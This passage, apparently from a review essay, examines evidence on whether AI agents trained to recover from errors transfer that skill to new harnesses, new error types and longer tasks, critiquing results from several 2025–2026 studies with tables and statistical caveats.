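| Harness | Untrained model | ReTerm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 20.2% | 34.8% | 14.6 |
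| Terminus-2 | 22.5% | 32.6% | 10.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 19.1% | 25.8% | 6.7 |
| OpenHands | 15.7% | 28.1% | 12.4 |

The gain persisted under the unfamiliar harnesses but was smaller. It was six more tasks under mini-SWE-agent, compared with thirteen under the training harness. The gain could come from better error recovery or from better general skill at terminal tasks, and these figures can't distinguish the two. A model trained with standard GRPO reached 28.0% under the training harness, but Xie and colleagues didn't test it under the other three.

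The tests also covered subjects outside the training data. On SpreadsheetBench Verified, where the model edits spreadsheets, the score rose from 37.8% to 48.8%. On Aider Polyglot, a set of hard coding problems in six programming languages, it rose only from 17.3% to 20.4%. On the AIME mathematics competition, it rose from 76.7% to 86.7% for the 2024 problems and from 73.3% to 93.3% for the 2025 problems.

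The 20-point gain on AIME 2025 is the largest in the paper, but it is weak evidence about recovery. The test has 30 problems, so the gain amounts to six, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs. The problems also involve no environment, so the model has no failed attempt to continue from and no damage to repair. Its score may have risen because it catches slips in its own reasoning, or because it reasons better in general. Reinforcement learning on other tasks with checkable answers could improve reasoning, as could imitating a stronger model, which is how ReTerm's training begins. Xie and colleagues also capped each response at 16,000 tokens, so a model might score higher just because it learned to finish sooner. To separate these explanations, they would have to give the same test to a model trained for equally long on ordinary terminal tasks.

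Two coding benchmarks allow a rough version of that comparison. TMax-9B is a model of the same size, trained with reinforcement learning on terminal tasks from the same collection as ReTerm's, but with no special focus on recovery.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | TMax-9B | ReTerm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.2% | 53.5% | 58.4% |
| OpenThoughts-TBLite | 44.2% | 57.2% | 60.6% |

If TMax-9B started from the same untrained model, ordinary training would produce about 60% of ReTerm's gain on the first benchmark and 80% on the second. The comparison is rough because Xie and colleagues took other models' scores from published results, which may come from different harnesses.

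Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, measured how well one recovery skill transferred from simulation to a real robot. They trained ERR-VLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, to direct a simulated robot arm as it sorts objects into containers. The arm sometimes blocks the camera's view, and the model should then move it back to its resting position and look again. On the real robot, ERR-VLM did this in 37 of 47 cases without further training. An earlier version trained only on demonstrations did it in none of 50.

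The researchers counted the behaviour itself, so a general improvement at sorting can't explain this result. But recovery from a bad plan would be a harder test, because this skill is a single action, and the model's instructions tell it to use that action when something blocks the view.

### New types of error

An agent may also have to apply what it learned from one error to a different one. Duan and colleagues looked for this in every case where an agent repaired an error and then made another later in the same run. They did not train any model to recover.

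| Later error | Pairs of errors | Agent repaired the later error | Later repair took no more steps than the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | 200 | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| Different type | 413 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Agents repaired 51.7% of all the errors in the dataset. After repairing one error, they did much better than this on errors of the same type, but no better on errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that an agent can reuse the feedback and corrective actions from its first repair.

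Another explanation is that some errors are easy to repair. If an agent has already fixed one case of typing into the wrong field, it will probably fix the next one whether or not it learned anything from the first. The pairs also aren't independent, since a single run with five repaired errors can contribute ten pairs. A better test would give agents the second error both with and without the first repair in their history.

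The speed figures are harder to interpret because ties count in favour of the later repair. If experience made no difference, the later repair would take no more steps than the earlier one in half of the untied pairs and all of the tied ones. Ties are probably common, since the median repair on desktop tasks takes only two steps. If 59% of the pairs behind the 79.4% figure were ties, that figure would be expected without any learning.

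These results give little reason to expect that practice on one type of error will help with others. PALADIN's figures for unfamiliar errors are too doubtful to show whether it does. Until there is better evidence, it seems safer to include many types of error in the training data.

### From four steps to sixteen

Some methods have already been tested with longer episodes allowed than in training. Fission-GRPO trained models on single decisions and tested them over several turns. ReTerm's reinforcement learning limited each attempt to 32 turns and a 65,000-token context, while its tests allowed 256,000 tokens per task. But Xie and colleagues don't break down ReTerm's results by number of turns, so the whole gain could come from tasks that the model finished within 32 turns.

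*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of task length directly. Its tasks are chains of 4, 8 or 16 operations on tables, such as filtering or sorting rows. At each step, the agent sees all the tables produced so far and two possible next operations, with every setting filled in. It must choose the right one and write it as a tool call, and the tool does the calculation. If the agent chooses wrongly, the system rejects the call and leaves the tables unchanged. The agent may make twice as many calls as the task has steps, so it has room for mistakes.

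The table shows how many of 20 tasks each model completed.

| Model and training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7B, trained on 4-step tasks | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.7B, trained on tasks of the tested length | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 8B, trained on tasks of the tested length | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The second row tests transfer. The model was perfect on tasks of the length it had practised but failed every task four times as long. The third row shows that a model this small can learn the longer tasks. Each of these models was trained on 800 correct actions, although the actions in longer tasks came with more text to read.

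Each training example showed a correct history and the correct next action, so this experiment tests whether ordinary skill transfers to longer tasks, not whether error recovery does. It is still relevant because a model that can't choose the next step in a long task has little chance of repairing a mistake in one.

Nie and colleagues also tested the model at each step of a 16-step task with every earlier step done correctly. From the fifth step onwards, it chose the right operation 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing between two options. Accumulated mistakes therefore don't explain the failure. The chance of an error rose once the task went beyond the practised length, which the earlier calculation doesn't account for because it uses a constant error rate.

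One likely cause is the growing number of tables on display. When shown the contents of only the table needed for the next step, the same model completed 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. That display partly gives away the answer, so the researchers also tested both displays with the needed table named. The model then completed 7 of 20 tasks with all the tables visible and 19 of 20 with only the relevant contents visible. Knowing which table was needed helped, but showing the other tables' contents still reduced the number of tasks completed.

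Prompt length alone doesn't seem to be the problem. When Nie and colleagues added eight irrelevant tables to the 8-step tasks, the average prompt grew from 542 to 2,390 tokens, but completions fell only from 8 to 7 out of 20.

The study also includes a small test of recovery, in which an 8B model trained on error-free 16-step tasks took over after four correct steps and one rejected call. It completed all 50 tasks and had no further calls rejected. So a model that knows a task well may not need special training to recover from an error that changes nothing. The result doesn't extend to errors that damage files or data, which can't happen in this environment.

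Larger models may also cope better with length. Qwen3.8-27B, with no training on these tables, completed 16 of 20 tasks that were 16 steps long, although every run had at least one rejected call. But when Nie and colleagues trained the 27B model on ScienceWorld tasks that needed at most 24 actions, it completed 26 of 30 runs on new tasks within that limit and only 5 of 30 on tasks that needed 41 to 100. The longer tasks were also of different kinds, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

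### How much of a long run to imitate

Another way to study length is to shorten the demonstrations. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four versions of Qwen3-8B on the same set of about 59,000 successful terminal runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. They cut the runs off after about 4,000 tokens for one version, and after about 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 for the others. They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0.

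| Cut-off (tokens) | Training hours | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Successes with an error message | Successes without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10.2 | 24 | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| 8,000 | 21.7 | 25 | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 35.4 | 29 | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 50.8 | 26 | 110 | 83 | 27 |

(The paper's introduction labels the task counts as percentages, but they are the same numbers.)

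Performance improved as the cut-off rose to 12,000 tokens, then levelled off. The model trained with the longest cut-off solved three fewer tasks than the 12,000-token model and had almost the same number of successful attempts, although its training took 43% longer. Successful runs also got longer, from an average of 10.8 turns to 12.7. Dang and colleagues interpret this as over-persistence, in which the agent keeps changing work that is already good enough. On a web-scraping task, the 16,000-token model often produced a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, then broke the script trying to fix it.

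Dang and colleagues also conclude that longer demonstrations help agents recover, because successful attempts that included an error message rose from 61 to 83. But successes without one rose proportionally more, from 17 to 27, so the share that included an error message fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. The model got better at the tasks in general, and these counts don't show an additional improvement in recovery. Calculating a recovery rate would also require the number of failed attempts with an error, which the paper doesn't report.

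The classification is also crude, because a program searched the terminal output for signs of trouble such as "command not found". It therefore counts a successful run with a harmless error as a recovery, but misses runs in which the agent noticed and fixed a mistake that produced no error message. The researchers also classified successful runs on 36 tasks by hand and found that the share with a repaired error rose from 39% to 44%. They acknowledge that this share alone isn't evidence of persistence, since some tasks are almost impossible to complete without an error.

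One such task, modernising an old Fortran program, gives more direct evidence. The build always fails at first, and the agent then has to repair it. The model completed this task in 2 of 8 attempts with the shortest cut-off, 3 of 8 with each of the middle ones, and 7 of 8 with the longest. This is what one would expect if the late parts of a demonstration teach repair, but the result comes from a single task.

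Dang and colleagues explain the levelling-off as a trade-off. Suppose a model learns from the first H decisions of N demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, its extra imitation error over the whole run, compared with the best possible model, is at most

B(H) + c√((C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N)

B(H) is the error that can remain because training leaves out later decisions, and it falls as H grows. C(H) measures the complexity of the behaviour the model has to learn and rises with H, while c is a constant. With a fixed number of demonstrations, there may be a point where adding later decisions increases the error from complexity more than it reduces B(H). The bound applies to the model's error in imitating the teacher, not its task completion rate, so it is consistent with the levelling-off but doesn't predict where it occurs.

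Training on short runs first worked better than training on long ones from the start. The 8,000-token model was trained further on half of the longer runs, up to 16,000 tokens, using the half to which it already assigned the highest probability. It then succeeded in 122 attempts, compared with 110 for the original 16,000-token model, and took 39.1 hours to train instead of 50.8. Training on a random half gave 121 successes, so the order of training seems to have mattered more than the choice of runs in this comparison.

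The study is also limited as evidence about short episodes because its short versions contain only the beginnings of tasks, where few things have gone wrong yet. A recovery episode can be just as short but start from a late failure. So the poor results at 4,000 tokens are a reason to be wary of cutting off the ends of demonstrations, but not of restarting near an error. The four models also received different amounts of training, since each made two passes over its data and the longer versions contained more text.

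### Recovery practice on short and long episodes

ERR-VLM most clearly compares training with and without recovery practice. Wang and colleagues planted three kinds of error in the robot simulation: an object in the wrong place, an arm blocking the camera, and a missing object or container. They saved the state after each error and let the model practise from those states, from ordinary starting points, and from partway through a task. A second version practised the same number of times but never started from an error.

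The test has 1,503 episodes, split about evenly between short ones with up to 10 subtasks and long ones with more. Strict success requires the model to complete everything without handling an irrelevant object or misplacing one, and then to declare the task finished.

| Training | Success, short | Success, long | Strict success, short | Strict success, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 24.1% | 13.8% | 11.7% | 9.6% |
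| Plus reinforcement learning without error states | 35.0% | 15.0% | 16.6% | 11.7% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with error states | 38.9% | 29.4% | 23.3% | 18.5% |

Reinforcement learning without error states improved performance by 10.9 points on short episodes but only 1.2 on long ones. Adding the error states improved performance by another 3.9 points on short episodes and 14.4 on long ones. This pattern would be expected if recovery matters more in long tasks, which offer more chances to make a mistake.

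However, error states raised strict success about equally at both lengths, by 6.7 points on short episodes and 6.8 on long ones. The extra benefit on long episodes therefore comes from runs that completed the task without meeting the strict criterion. These runs rose from 3.3% to 10.9% of long episodes but fell from 18.4% to 15.6% of short ones. In many of the additional long runs, the model may have made a mistake and repaired it. In some, it may instead have made a harmless mistake or ended without declaring that it had finished.

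The experiment's strengths are that it isolated recovery practice, kept the number of attempts equal and used hundreds of test episodes at each length. But the training seems to have included long tasks as well as short ones, so the experiment doesn't test transfer from short to long tasks. A third of the test episodes also begin with one of the three kinds of planted error that the model with recovery practice had trained on. The paper doesn't give results by length for episodes that start without a planted error.

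Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the contrast. In another experiment, the researchers removed a rule that adjusts the learning signal for individual actions. Success on short episodes fell from 38.9% to 24.5%, while success on long ones rose slightly, to 29.9%. It is not obvious why the rule would matter only for short episodes. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much the gap between short and long episodes varies by chance.

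### Tens of turns and 27-hour tasks

Of these experiments, only the state representation study trains agents on short tasks and tests them on much longer ones. The table shows how close each design comes to that.

| Study | Model size | Length in training | Length in testing | Equal training computation? | Recovery isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 9B | Up to 32 turns in reinforcement learning | Up to 256,000 tokens | Not stated | Partly, on one benchmark |
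| Nie and colleagues | 1.7B | 4 steps | 4 to 16 steps | No, but equal numbers of actions | No |
| Dang and colleagues | 8B | Up to 16,000 tokens | Successful runs averaged 11 to 13 turns at the longest two cut-offs | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 2B | Short and long episodes | Up to and above 10 subtasks | Equal numbers of attempts | Yes |

Current agents attempt much longer tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an agent's ability by its time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. In a November 2026 report, METR, the evaluation organisation behind that work, described models' AI research and development skills as growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. It put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

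Human hours don't convert directly into turns, since an agent may write a whole program in one turn and take ten turns on a faulty installation. As a rough illustration, if each turn replaced five minutes of human work, a 27-hour task would take 324 turns, about ten times the limit in ReTerm's reinforcement learning. SPROUT's software tasks are closer to this scale, but its first attempts at each task start from the beginning, so the method doesn't test whether short practice is enough.

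The agents in METR's comparison are also far more capable than the small models in these experiments. On the robot tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on short and long episodes (40.4% and 41.6%), while Qwen3.8-Max fell from 65.4% to 45.0%. A stronger model may therefore have no trouble at a length where a 1.7B model fails, and may start to struggle only at lengths these studies didn't reach.

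Short tests can also miss improvements that matter in long tasks. Suppose an agent does lasting damage in 0.2% of its turns, and recovery training halves that to 0.1%. By the earlier per-step calculation, success changes as follows:

| Length of task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 turns | 94% | 97% |
| 324 turns | 52% | 72% |

The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the 3-point gain at 32 turns amounts to fewer than three tasks and could easily be chance. The 20-point gain at 324 turns would be about 18 tasks.

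This calculation assumes that recovery works as well on turn 300 as on turn 10. In a real run, the agent may have a long history of its own mistakes by turn 300, more files to check and fewer turns left for repairs. To test the assumption, researchers would need to compare two models with equal training, one with recovery practice and one without, on tasks of the same kind at 30, 100 and 300 turns. They would also need to plant the same errors early and late in each run to measure whether the recovery rate falls with length.
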